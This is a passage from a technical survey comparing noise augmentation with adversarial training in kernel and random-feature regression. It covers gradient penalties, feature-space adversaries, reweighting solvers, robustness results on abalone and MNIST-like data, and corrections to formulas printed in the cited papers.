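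None of the experiments compares noise with an adversary of matching strength on the same data, so they test the predicted overfitting but not the prediction that the two coincide.

*Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (2023) also approximates wide networks by linearised models but explains overfitting differently. In that analysis, very long adversarial training returns the network to the solution of ordinary training, so it loses the robustness it had gained. In Zhang and Li's account, the network moves away from the ordinary solution towards a function that is flat at the data and too steep elsewhere. Early stopping should help under both accounts, so its success is not evidence for one over the other.

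### Other attacks, weaker penalties and more data

The equivalence between noise and an adversary depends on the adversary's perturbations being confined to a Euclidean ball. For another norm, the adversary's penalty at an exact fit is ε² times the squared dual norm of the gradient. For an ℓ∞ adversary, the penalty is ε²‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁², which no fixed noise distribution reproduces when there are several input dimensions. Zhang and Li extended their argument to some other symmetric sets, each with its own gradient penalty, and expected the equivalence with noise to fail for those sets.

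The limit formula suggests that this failure occurs only when λ is of about the same order as ε². When λ is much larger, the gradient penalty has no effect and every rule gives f₀. When λ is much smaller and the kernel's function space contains a function that fits the labels and is flat at every training point, all of these penalties are zero for that function. The ridge penalty then selects the smallest such function, whatever the shape of the attack or the noise, as long as the noise varies in every direction. For the quadratic kernel of Theorem 4, no such function exists unless all the labels are equal, so the shape can still affect the result.

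Zhang and Li conjecture that even weaker ridge penalties also make the function's higher derivatives vanish at the data. If λ is much smaller than ε²ᵏ, all derivatives up to order k should vanish there, so a λ much smaller than ε⁴ should remove the second derivatives as well as the gradients. In the two-point example, the simplest polynomial whose first two derivatives vanish at each end has a largest slope of 1.875, compared with 1.5 for the cubic. If the third derivative vanishes too, the largest slope is about 2.19. Zhang and Li add that the noise and adversarial solutions might be very different under these weaker penalties, so the common limit may not extend to them.

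Without a ridge penalty, there may be no solution. Functions in the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel can be arbitrarily close to constant on a small ball around each training point, but they are analytic, so a function that is exactly constant on one ball is constant everywhere. If the labels differ, the adversarial loss can therefore get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it, and the RKHS norm grows without bound as the loss approaches zero. The same holds for noise spread over the whole ball. A simulation with 40 fixed noise vectors per point avoids this, because a function can fit finitely many noisy copies exactly.

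The theorem also keeps the training inputs fixed while ε shrinks, so it describes perturbations much smaller than the distances between inputs. If ε is more than half the distance between two inputs with different labels, an adversary can move both to the same place, and no function can fit both labels there. With 1,000 evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1, ε would have to be far below 0.001. Zhang and Li leave to future work the case where ε does not depend on the data.

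Fitting the labels exactly can do more harm when the attack has a fixed size. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) found that under strong attacks, more data can make interpolating estimators less robust. On real data, as a neural network's training error fell, its ordinary prediction error rose at most slightly. But its average error under attacks of size 0.1 rose from 1.3 to 3.0, although the 3.0 figure varied widely between runs.

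The evidence from kernel classifiers is more favourable. Yadav and colleagues tested kernel machines, including kernel ridge regression that fitted the training labels almost exactly, against attacks on image data. They found that the kernel machines were up to 40 percentage points more accurate under attack than neural networks trained without adversarial training, and concluded that near-interpolation may be compatible with robustness on test data. A classifier is right whenever the correct class scores highest, so errors in its numerical output that would count fully in regression may not change its prediction.

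## Larger noise in kernel and random-feature models: why the second moment is no longer enough

When perturbations are tiny, noise and a Euclidean adversary both act on a kernel model through its gradients at the training points. At a fixed perturbation size, the gradients only approximate these effects. Under squared loss, the effect of noise has an exact formula that depends on the mean and covariance of the perturbed feature vectors, not just on the second moment of the input noise.

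### The exact loss at any noise level

The mean squared distance of a random quantity from a fixed number y is the squared distance of its mean from y, plus its variance. Applied to the prediction at a noisy input, this gives

E[(y − f(x + ξ))²] = (y − E f(x + ξ))² + Var f(x + ξ).

A kernel model is linear in its features, so the mean prediction is ⟨f, ψ(x)⟩, where ψ(x) = E φ(x + ξ) is the averaged feature map. If Λ is the covariance of φ(xᵢ + ξ), averaged over the training points, the decomposition that Morisset and colleagues give for augmented losses becomes, for noise augmentation,

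(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ⟨f, ψ(xᵢ)⟩)² + ⟨f, Λf⟩.

With the linear kernel, ψ(x) = x and Λ = S, so the penalty is again βᵀSβ. With a nonlinear kernel, ψ and Λ generally depend on the whole distribution of the noise, so two distributions with the same S can give different objectives.

*A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (Dao, Gu and colleagues, 2018) derives a similar split for general smooth convex losses. To first order, augmentation replaces the features by their averages. To second order, it adds a variance penalty weighted by the curvature of the loss. The second-order formula is exact for squared loss because its curvature is constant. In tests on rotated, cropped and blurred images, test predictions from the full formula had 6 to 9 times less disagreement with those from real augmentation than predictions from the variance penalty alone. At least for transformations of this kind, treating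 augmentation only as a penalty therefore leaves out a large effect of averaging the features.

The adversarial loss has an exact form too. As the input moves around the ball of radius ε, the prediction of a continuous model covers an interval. Let M be the midpoint of that interval and H half its length. The point of the interval farthest from y is at a distance of |y − M| + H, so the worst squared error is

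(|y − M| + H)².

The noise objective replaces M in the adversarial objective with the mean prediction and H² with the variance, and it has no cross term. In a linear model, M is the prediction at x itself and H is ε‖β‖\*. In a kernel model, finding M and H requires searching the ball for the highest and lowest predictions. The noise objective, by contrast, is quadratic in f and has a closed-form solution once ψ and Λ are known.

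### A wider and lower Gaussian kernel

For the kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²) and independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each coordinate of both inputs, the averaged kernel is

⟨ψ(x), ψ(x′)⟩ = (1 + 4γσ²)^(−d/2) · exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²/(1 + 4γσ²)).

*Learning from Distributions via Support Measure Machines* (Muandet, Dinuzzo and colleagues, 2012) gives a more general version in which each input has its own noise covariance. The noise widens the kernel by a factor of √(1 + 4γσ²) and lowers its peak. In one dimension with γ = ½ and σ = 1, the kernel becomes 1.73 times as wide and its peak falls from 1 to 0.58.

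In high dimensions, the kernel's loss of height matters more than its widening. Zhang and Li's MNIST experiments use a kernel with γ = 1/768 on 784-pixel images. Noise of standard deviation 1 per pixel, which matches an adversary of radius 1 in second moment, widens this kernel by only 0.3% but reduces its height from 1 to 0.13. The height is the squared length of the averaged feature vector. Every unperturbed feature vector has length 1, so the other 0.87 is feature variance, which the training objective penalises through Λ.

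Muandet and colleagues trained support vector machines on the averaged features and left out the variance, which they point out differs from training on infinitely many noisy samples. Under squared loss, the two objectives differ by exactly the penalty ⟨f, Λf⟩. Even without that penalty, the kernel's lower height strengthens the regularisation. In kernel ridge regression on the averaged features, dividing the kernel by 7.7 (the drop in the MNIST example) has the same effect on the averaged predictions as multiplying λ by 7.7.

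Averaging also explains why derivatives at the training points can give a poor estimate of the loss under noise. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, connected Gaussian noise to the heat kernel. If the values of f were temperatures, the mean prediction would be the temperature after heat had spread for a time proportional to σ². They concluded that the accuracy of a Taylor approximation depends on how smooth the function is globally. A function can be flat around every training point and still have a large loss when the noise reaches beyond those flat regions.

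### A parabola with one coefficient

The model f(x) = ax² has one input, one coefficient and the single feature x². Let the noise have mean zero, variance σ², third moment m₃ = E[ξ³] and fourth moment m₄ = E[ξ⁴]. With r = y − ax², the expected squared error is

r² − 2raσ² + a²(4x²σ² + 4xm₃ + m₄).

In the exact split, the averaged feature is x² + σ² and the feature variance is 4x²σ² + 4xm₃ + m₄ − σ⁴.

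Gaussian noise has m₄ = 3σ⁴, while a coin flip between +σ and −σ has m₄ = σ⁴. Both have variance σ², but their expected losses differ by 2a²σ⁴ at every x. The third moment matters when the noise is skewed, because a skewed distribution and its mirror image have the same variance but give different expected losses unless x = 0. More generally, the expected loss of a polynomial model of degree p depends on noise moments up to order 2p.

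The table gives the increase in loss at an exactly fitted point for a = 1 and σ = ε. The gradient penalty is σ²f′(x)², which is 4x²σ² here.

| Input x | Size σ = ε | Gradient penalty | Coin-flip noise | Gaussian noise | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0400 | 0.0401 | 0.0403 | 0.0441 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

At size 0.1 the gradient penalty is within 1% of the true increase for both kinds of noise, but about 10% too low for the adversary. The adversary always moves the input outwards, where the parabola is steeper, whereas the coin flip moves it inwards half the time.

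The fitted coefficients differ as well. When the model is trained on the single point x = 1, y = 1 at perturbation size 0.5, the fitted a is 0.49 with coin-flip noise, 0.47 with Gaussian noise and 0.80 with the adversary. The adversarial solution puts the label halfway between the lowest and highest predictions on the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, even though a = 1 would fit the point exactly.

At x = 0 the gradient is zero for every a, so a gradient penalty does not penalise a. Yet if the label is 0, noise raises the loss by a²m₄ and the adversary raises it by a²ε⁴. These increases are equal for coin-flip noise with σ = ε, or for Gaussian noise with σ ≈ 0.76ε. At points with a nonzero gradient, tiny noise of any shape matches the adversary when σ = ε, so no single Gaussian variance works at both kinds of point. Making the perturbations smaller does not help, because at x = 0 Gaussian noise with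 σ = ε always raises the loss three times as much as the adversary does.

Noise and adversarial training choose very different coefficients when the label at x = 0 is 1. The model predicts 0 there regardless of a, so the clean loss is always 1. Noise moves the input to points where the model can fit the label, and the expected loss is lowest at a = σ²/m₄, which is 1/σ² for the coin flip and 1/(3σ²) for Gaussian noise. The adversary can always leave the input at 0, so the worst-case loss is at least 1, and every a from 0 to 2/ε² attains this minimum. Any positive ridge penalty then makes adversarial training choose a = 0, while noise of standard deviation 0.1 with no ridge penalty gives a = 100 for the coin flip and about 33 for Gaussian noise.

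An equivalence based on gradients compares terms of order ε². At these points the gradient is zero, so the only term of that order is the second-derivative term in Bishop's expansion, which gives the −2raσ² above but not the fourth moment. A flexible kernel model with a weak ridge penalty comes close to this case because it becomes nearly flat at all of its training points, and the fourth-order terms are then most of what remains there.

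None of this contradicts the limit theorem of Zhang and Li, which covers only vanishing perturbations.

### Random features and Gaussian noise

A random-feature model is a kernel model with a finite list of features:

f(x) = Σⱼ θⱼ h(wⱼᵀx).

The weight vectors wⱼ are random and stay fixed, h is a nonlinear activation function, and training chooses only the coefficients θ. The model is a neural network with one hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained.

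For Gaussian noise, the exact split becomes much simpler here when the dimensions are large. In the limit that Dhifallah and Lu derived for many noisy copies, the model trains on the clean inputs with a different activation and the weighted ridge penalty

c₁‖Wᵀθ‖₂² + c₂‖θ‖₂²,

where W is the matrix with rows wⱼ. The vector Wᵀθ gives, up to a constant, the coefficients of the model's linear part, so the first term resembles the ridge penalty of a linear model. The constant c₁ measures how strongly a feature responds linearly to the noise, and c₂ is the rest of its variance. A feature covariance with a separate entry for every pair of features has shrunk to two numbers and a known matrix.

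The result assumes Gaussian inputs and noise, and labels from a fixed "teacher" model. It also relies on a conjecture that Gaussian variables with the same means and covariances can replace the random features, even though noisy copies of one input are correlated. Related work had supported such replacements for data without copies. Dhifallah and Lu report that the result agrees with simulations even in moderate dimensions, which is decent evidence for the conjecture but not a proof.

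The shape of the noise distribution probably matters less here than it does for the parabola. A random wⱼ spreads over many coordinates, so if the noise coordinates are independent, wⱼᵀξ is a sum of many small terms and is nearly Gaussian. Coin-flip noise should then produce almost the same penalty as Gaussian noise. This approximation can fail when the overall length of the noise vector varies. For example, if ξ is zero most of the time and occasionally large in every coordinate at once, wⱼᵀξ is far from Gaussian, and S alone would again not determine the penalty.

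### Random features under any augmentation

The May 2026 theory of Morisset and colleagues drops both the Gaussian noise and the conjecture. It covers any fixed feature map that does not change too abruptly, and augmentations that may shift the average features or alter the labels. Training puts a share q of the weight on the augmented data and the rest on the originals. The estimator then inverts the matrix

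(1 − q)C + qC′ + qΛ + λI,

where C is the second-moment matrix of the original features and C′ that of the averaged ones. The first three terms make up the effective covariance. C′ acts like additional data and Λ like an additional, usually uneven, ridge penalty.

Their main theorem gives a formula for the test error. It assumes that the number of features grows no faster than the number of samples, that the inputs behave roughly like Gaussian vectors, and that the feature means and covariances vary smoothly with the input. The theorem also covers models whose features differ from those that generated the labels.

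The formula is easiest to interpret when the model is correct and augmentation leaves the average features and the labels unchanged. Augmentation then only adds qΛ to λI, so it helps if it varies features that carry little signal and hurts if it varies useful ones. Input noise rarely leaves the average of nonlinear features exactly unchanged. For example, it changed the average of x² to x² + σ².

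In synthetic tests with 1,000 inputs and 700 features, Morisset and colleagues replaced random coordinates with noise. This lowered the test error at every ridge strength from 0.01 to 1. Nearly all the gain came from lower variance between training sets, and the bias barely rose until the augmentation was very strong. They argue that the model was already biased because it had the wrong features, so any extra bias was hard to notice.

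They also predicted the missing 5 × 5 centre of MNIST digits from the other 759 pixels. On raw pixels, the predicted and measured errors were nearly indistinguishable. With a nonlinear feature map, they differed visibly around the peak of the error curve. Additive noise, random masking and a mixture of the two all beat ridge regression without augmentation when data were scarce.

That last comparison overstates the benefit of the noise, because λ was fixed at 0.001 throughout. On raw pixels, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 and half the weight is exactly ridge regression with λ = 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.0625 ≈ 0.032, so raising λ would have given the same improvement. The theorem's error bound is also too large to be useful at these settings. It grows like λ^(−9/2)/√n, and λ^(−9/2) is about 3 × 10¹³ at λ = 0.001, so the evidence that the formula is accurate there comes from the simulations.

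### Random features and an adversary

In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) analysed random-feature regression with a Euclidean adversary. They assumed standard Gaussian inputs, noisy linear labels, weight vectors of length 1, and a ReLU activation, max(0, x), shifted to have mean zero. The dimension, the number of features and the number of samples all grow in proportion.

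The total squared change that a perturbation of length ε can make to the hidden units' inputs is limited, and many units have to share it. Most inputs therefore move very little, few units switch between zero and positive, and the model is almost linear within the ball. The length of its gradient is also nearly the same at almost every training point. In the limit, adversarial training minimises

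(1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + ε‖Jθ‖₂)²,

with a matrix J that depends only on W. So the cross term survives in this nonlinear model, at a radius that does not shrink.

For ReLU features in large dimensions, ‖Jθ‖₂² is close to ¼‖Wᵀθ‖₂² + ¼‖θ‖₂², apart from a correction along the direction in which all coefficients are equal. This has the same form as the penalty from Gaussian noise. At σ = ε, the coefficient of ‖Wᵀθ‖₂² is ε²/4 under both rules, but the coefficient of ‖θ‖₂² differs between them.

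| Size σ = ε | Adversary, squared part | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

At size 0.1 the two penalties are nearly the same, so the cross term is the main difference. At size 1 the noise penalty on ‖θ‖₂² is little more than half the adversary's. Noise of this size changes each unit's input by about as much as the data do, so many units switch on or off, and averaging over the noise also rounds off the corner of the ReLU. Under an adversary of matching strength, the model is still almost linear.

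Hassani and Javanmard mainly studied how the number of features affects the error under attack. In one comparison, with 100 dimensions and 300 samples, their formula matched gradient descent closely. Without an adversary, very large models had the lowest error. With an attack radius of 1 or more, the error under attack first rose with the number of features, peaked when there were more features than samples, and then fell, but never below the error of a model that always predicts zero. The two noise analyses measure error on clean test data, so these results do not show that noise is the better regulariser for large models.

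There seems to be no theorem or experiment that compares the functions fitted by the same kernel or random-feature model under both rules at a fixed, matched size. The table above compares penalties, and two models with similar penalties can still differ because of the cross term and the changed activation. The November 2026 experiments of Yadav and colleagues include an adversarially trained kernel model but no noise-augmented one, so they don't provide this comparison.

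## Perturbing kernel features instead of inputs

A kernel model is linear in its features but not in its inputs, so training it against the worst input perturbation requires a search. In their 2025 work on kernels, Ribeiro and colleagues avoid this search by letting the adversary perturb the feature vector φ(x) directly. The resulting method is to kernel ridge regression what Euclidean adversarial training of a linear model is to ordinary ridge regression.

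### An adversary in feature space

Suppose the adversary may replace φ(x) with φ(x) + u, where u is any element of the RKHS with norm at most ε. The model is linear in φ(x), so the closed form from linear regression applies with f in place of β. With residual r = y − f(x), the worst squared error is exactly

(|r| + ε‖f‖)².

The cross term in the average loss is 2εm‖f‖, where m is again the mean absolute residual. The earlier results for a Euclidean adversary also hold here, including the exact fits at small radii. The zero function is a solution once ε reaches √(yᵀKy)/Σᵢ|yᵢ|, where K is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, so every useful radius lies below this threshold. For a Gaussian kernel, the threshold is at most 1 because no entry of K exceeds 1.

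For example, suppose two training inputs have labels 1 and −1 and kernel value k. When ε is below √((1 − k)/2), the trained function fits both labels exactly, and when ε is above it, the function is zero. This threshold is half the distance between the two feature vectors, so above it the adversary can move both vectors to the same point, where no function can fit both labels.

### The matching random noise

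If u is instead random, with mean zero and variance σ² in every direction, then ⟨f, u⟩ has variance σ²‖f‖². The expected squared error is r² + σ²‖f‖², and minimising it gives kernel ridge regression with λ = σ². When σ = ε, the feature adversary's loss exceeds this expected error by the cross term 2εm‖f‖.

This derivation is only formal when the RKHS has infinitely many dimensions, as it does for a Gaussian kernel. The squared length of u is the sum of its squared coordinates in an orthonormal basis. If the coordinates are independent Gaussians of variance σ², infinitely many terms of average size σ² add up to infinity, with probability 1. Such a u has no finite norm, so it is not an element of the RKHS. (Heavy-tailed noise can avoid this. One can pick basis direction j with probability pⱼ and move a distance σ/√pⱼ along it, with a random sign. Every draw then has finite length and the second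 moments are isotropic, but the mean squared length is still infinite.)

Genuine noise can still reproduce the kernel ridge solution on a given dataset. The n training feature vectors span at most n dimensions, and the solution lies in that span. Noise with variance σ² in each direction of the span, and none elsewhere, has mean squared length at most nσ². The smallest-norm minimiser of the expected loss under this noise is the kernel ridge solution.

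Input noise cannot have this effect, because φ(x) + u is usually not the feature vector of any input. Under a Gaussian kernel, every input has a feature vector of length 1, so the total variance of the perturbed features stays below 1 however strong the input noise is. This variance cannot be equal in every direction because the feature space has infinitely many dimensions. Input noise also changes the average features, unlike zero-mean feature noise.

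The gap between adversary and noise widens when a model combines several kernels, f = f₁ + … + fₚ. Ribeiro and colleagues let the adversary move each kernel's feature vector by up to ε, and the worst squared error becomes

(|r| + ε Σⱼ ‖fⱼ‖)².

The sum of norms has a kink wherever a component fⱼ is zero, so training can remove a whole kernel from the model, much as training against an ℓ∞ adversary can set a coefficient to zero. Adding isotropic noise to every kernel's features instead gives the penalty σ² Σⱼ ‖fⱼ‖², which has no kink.

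### A bound on attacks against inputs

Defending against the feature adversary also limits the loss from attacks on inputs, as Ribeiro and colleagues show in a short proof. Suppose an input perturbation δ moves the feature vector by a distance of at most ε. Then the shift u = φ(x + δ) − φ(x) is also available to the feature adversary and has the same effect on the prediction. The worst loss over all such δ therefore cannot exceed (|r| + ε‖f‖)². The bound holds for every f and for perturbations of any size, and the proof doesn't need a Taylor expansion.

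To use the bound, an analyst has to know which input perturbations a given ε covers. The squared distance between two feature vectors is k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′). For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²) this equals 2 − 2exp(−γ‖δ‖₂²), and requiring it to be at most ε² gives

‖δ‖₂ ≤ √((1/γ) · log(2/(2 − ε²)))

for ε below √2. The published table has ε where this formula has ε². The appendix explains the slip, since it uses the expression for the squared distance as if it were the distance. At the small radii people use in training, the printed formula promises too much protection.

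| Feature radius ε | Input radius covered (γ = 1) | Input radius from the printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.071 |
| 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The exponential and Laplacian kernels need the same correction. The exponential kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂) has a sharp peak at zero distance, so a small change in the input causes a much larger change in its features. With γ = 1, a feature radius of 0.1 covers input changes of only up to 0.005.

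The entry for polynomial kernels has a different problem. Its proof shows that a small feature distance implies a small input distance, but the bound requires the converse. For the kernel (1 + xx′)² at x = 0, under the printed rule, a feature radius of 0.01 covers an input move of 0.1, but that move shifts the feature vector by 0.14.

Even with the correct radius, the bound can be very loose, because most directions in feature space do not correspond to any change of the input. For example, the function f(x) = k(x, x₀) has norm 1 and peaks at x₀. Moving the input away from x₀ by δ, with γ‖δ‖₂² = 0.01, lowers the prediction by 0.01. The same move shifts the feature vector by 0.14, so the feature adversary can change the prediction by 0.14. Yadav and colleagues call earlier feature-space methods for support vector machines "often over-conservative" for a similar reason. With a linear kernel,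 the two adversaries are identical, so the bound is exact.

### Training by repeated kernel ridge regression

The loss is convex in f, and the solver is the reweighting algorithm from linear regression adapted to kernels. After each weighted kernel ridge fit, the updates are

wᵢ = 1 + ε‖f‖/|rᵢ| and λ = ε² + εm/‖f‖.

For given weights, the coefficients α in f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) solve the linear system

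(K + nλW⁻¹)α = y,

where W is the diagonal matrix of weights. A large weight shrinks the diagonal term for that sample, so the model fits its label more closely.

The paper prints the reciprocals of the correct formulas behind these weights. The derivation uses the same identity as in the linear case, with two positive numbers that must add up to 1. These should be |r|/(|r| + ε‖f‖) and ε‖f‖/(|r| + ε‖f‖), but the printed expressions each exceed 1, so they cannot add up to 1. Anyone who programmed the method from the text would give a sample whose residual equals ε‖f‖ a weight of ½ instead of 2, and samples with smaller residuals would lose influence when they should gain it.

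Each round takes about as much computation as one ordinary kernel ridge fit, which is on the order of n³ operations, and the method usually needs only a few rounds. The iterations converge when the updates include the same kind of small constant as in the linear version. An approximate solver for the linear system would reduce the computation per round to order n², but Ribeiro and colleagues did not test this for kernels.

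### A radius that ignores the noise level

Ribeiro and colleagues also use the feature adversary purely as a regulariser for clean data. Let the labels be yᵢ = f\*(xᵢ) + τwᵢ, where f\* is the true function, R is its RKHS norm, τ is the size of the label noise and the wᵢ have mean square 1. The error is the average of (f(xᵢ) − f\*(xᵢ))² over the training inputs. It depends on how well a function of limited norm can fit the noise. To measure this, let κ be the largest value of (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢg(xᵢ) over functions g of norm at most 1. For Gaussian noise and a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, κ is on average at most 1/√n.

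A function of norm t that follows the noise can lower the mean squared residual by at most about 2τκt. To keep such a function from lowering the training objective, the penalty must rise by at least as much. The cross term adds 2εmt, and for Gaussian noise m is about 0.8τ unless the model fits the labels closely. The noise level τ therefore cancels, and ε only has to be somewhat larger than κ, so a radius proportional to 1/√n works at any noise level. In kernel ridge regression, increasing the norm from R to R + t raises the penalty by about 2λRt. The noise level does not cancel there, and the right λ is about τκ/R, so choosing it requires knowing the signal-to-noise ratio.

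| Method | Strength | Order of the error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Feature adversary | ε ∝ 1/√n | τR/√n + R²/n |
| Kernel ridge, ratio τ/R unknown | λ ∝ 1/√n | (τ² + R²)/√n |
| Kernel ridge, ratio τ/R known | λ ∝ τ/(R√n) | τR/√n |

If τ is ten times R or a tenth of R, the bound in the second row is about ten times the one in the third.

These bounds are more useful for understanding scaling than for predicting performance on a particular dataset. With the printed constants and ε = κ, the adversarial bound is 32τR/√n + 16R²/n. Predicting zero everywhere has an error of at most R², so when τ equals R, the bound is informative only with more than about 1,000 samples. The theorem also requires the radius to be at least a constant times κ, but this condition is missing from its statement. If f\* is zero, the printed bound is zero at every radius, yet training with a tiny radius would fit the label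 noise exactly.

A second bound gives faster rates but, unlike the first, requires knowing the signal-to-noise ratio to choose ε, as with the Euclidean adversary in linear models. For a linear kernel in d dimensions, this bound is of order τ²d/n, provided that ε is at most of order (τ/R)·(d/n).

In simulations with a smooth target function, the default radius did nearly as well as cross-validated kernel ridge regression. Across four kernels, the test error scaled as n to a power between −0.92 and −1.08 with the default radius, and between −1.02 and −1.14 with cross-validation. On a target with jumps, cross-validation did better. With one of the smoother kernels, the exponent was −0.45 for the default radius and −0.73 for cross-validation, so the default only partly adapts to rough functions.

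On five real datasets without attacks, the two methods performed almost equally well. The largest difference in R² was 0.02, on a dataset of only 60 locations. The default radius removed the need to search over λ, but both methods still needed cross-validation to choose the kernel's width.

### Predicting the age of abalone

Ribeiro and colleagues then attacked the inputs at test time. In their main example, the task is to predict the age of abalone, a shellfish, from eight physical measurements. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always guessing the average age.

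| Training method | R², clean data | R², Euclidean attack of 0.1 | R², ℓ∞ attack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature adversary, default radius | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature adversary, ε = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature adversary, ε = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Kernel ridge, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Input adversary, Euclidean | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input adversary, ℓ∞ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

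The default radius did not reduce performance on clean data and made the model considerably more robust than kernel ridge regression. The largest radius gave the most protection against the strongest attack, but reduced the clean R² by a third. Results on wine quality followed the same pattern. On US crime data, the default radius was again much more robust than kernel ridge regression, with an R² of 0.44 compared with 0.21 under the ℓ∞ attack of 0.1, but the largest radius reached only 0.36. On the two smallest datasets, the differences were mostly within the spread of the results.

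The kernel's width determines whether the theoretical bound covers these attacks. For a Gaussian kernel, a feature radius of 0.01 covers Euclidean attacks up to 0.007 if γ = 1 and up to 0.22 if γ = 0.001. The search for γ included both values.

The most surprising result in the table is how poorly the input adversary did. A model that minimised the worst-case loss over input perturbations of length 0.1 would, on the training data, do at least as well against that attack as any other function in the RKHS. Yet on the test data, the model trained with the input adversary was barely more robust than kernel ridge regression. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature version is easier to optimise, which is plausible because they trained the input version by gradient descent for 300 passes through the data. The input version may also have overfitted to the attacks on the training points. The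 radius is uncertain too, since it is 0.05 in the text and 0.1 in the table. The result is a good argument that the feature adversary is convenient, but only weak evidence that perturbing features protects better than solving the input problem well.

The comparison with kernel ridge regression is also limited, because cross-validation chose λ for clean accuracy. A larger λ would probably have made that model more robust but somewhat less accurate on clean data. In linear regression, the Euclidean adversary and ridge regression trace very similar paths on real data. Part of the adversary's advantage on abalone may therefore come from stronger shrinkage, which feature noise with a larger variance would also provide.

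### How robust are ordinary kernel machines?

Yadav and colleagues studied classification, mostly with kernel machines trained without adversarial training. The table gives the percentage of test images that two ordinary models classified correctly when an attacker could change each pixel by a limited amount. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The first number in each cell is for kernel ridge regression with a Laplacian kernel, and the second is for LeNet, a small convolutional network. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing, KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, and QMNIST contains handwritten digits.

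| Largest change per pixel | FashionMNIST | KMNIST | QMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.3 / 90.5 | 92.6 / 95.5 | 98.2 / 98.9 |
| 8/255 | 66.3 / 26.9 | 86.7 / 87.3 | 96.5 / 96.4 |
| 20/255 | 30.4 / 0.2 | 69.5 / 57.6 | 89.6 / 79.7 |
| 40/255 | 3.2 / 0.0 | 13.5 / 4.1 | 30.9 / 11.6 |

The kernel machine's advantage is large on the clothing dataset, but on the other two datasets it appears only under stronger attacks. A much larger convolutional network was more accurate than LeNet on clean inputs, but its accuracy fell faster as the attacks grew stronger, so LeNet's small size does not explain the gap.

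The choice of kernel and loss can matter more than the choice between a kernel machine and a network. On KMNIST at 40/255, kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy with a Gaussian kernel but 12.5% with a Laplacian kernel. An adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0%, though its training radius was only 16/255. The robustness of kernel logistic regression came with lower clean accuracy than almost all the other models had.

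Such figures may be unreliable because researchers developed the attacks for neural networks, and the attacks may fail on kernel machines. Yadav and colleagues checked this with an attack that does not use gradients. On the kernel machines themselves, it was weaker than the gradient-based attacks, which suggests that the gradients were not misleading. Random-feature approximations of the Laplacian kernel failed the check, so their apparent robustness is not reliable.

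For Gaussian random features, robustness grew with the number of features. Yadav and colleagues say this casts doubt on whether Hassani and Javanmard's theory, in which very large models are less robust, holds in practice. But that theory concerns adversarially trained regression, and Yadav and colleagues studied classifiers with ordinary training, so both results could be right.

### Approximate training against input attacks

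Yadav and colleagues also developed a method that perturbs the inputs. For two classes with logistic loss, a small ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε raises the loss at training point i by about ε(1 − pᵢ)‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This penalty is not convex in f, so they replace 1 − pᵢ with its upper limit of 1 and minimise

Σᵢ ℓᵢ(f(xᵢ)) + ε Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ + (λ/2)‖f‖²,

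where ℓᵢ is the logistic loss at point i.

The replacement makes the problem convex but removes the adversary's weighting of the samples. For example, a point classified correctly with probability 0.99 contributes 100 times as much to this penalty as to the first-order adversarial one. Unlike the feature adversary's loss, the objective also does not strictly bound the loss under an attack of finite size, because the method starts from a linear approximation.

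Penalising gradients also changes the solution to a weighted sum of kernel functions and their derivatives at the training points. For d-dimensional inputs, each training point has d + 1 coefficients instead of one, so a 784-pixel image has 785. With more than two classes, a compact form of the solution has fewer coefficients but makes the problem non-convex again. Training on the ten classes of FashionMNIST took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression and 12 minutes for an adversarially trained LeNet.

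The training improved robustness. Yadav and colleagues estimated the smallest perturbation that changes each model's classification of an image, using several hundred test images from each of the three datasets. The adversarially trained kernel machine was the most robust model on all three, but on FashionMNIST it also had the lowest clean accuracy of the 13 models compared. They did not include the feature adversary, so there is no direct comparison between a convex bound in feature space and this approximation in input space, which takes much more computation.

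Neither paper trains a kernel model on randomly perturbed inputs. The nearest substitute is the ridge penalty, which corresponds to isotropic feature noise. Yadav and colleagues found that varying the penalty's strength, λ, had little effect on robustness until λ was very large, when robustness improved and clean accuracy fell. Input noise instead gives an uneven penalty and also smooths the features. How much it would protect these models at a matched strength is untested.
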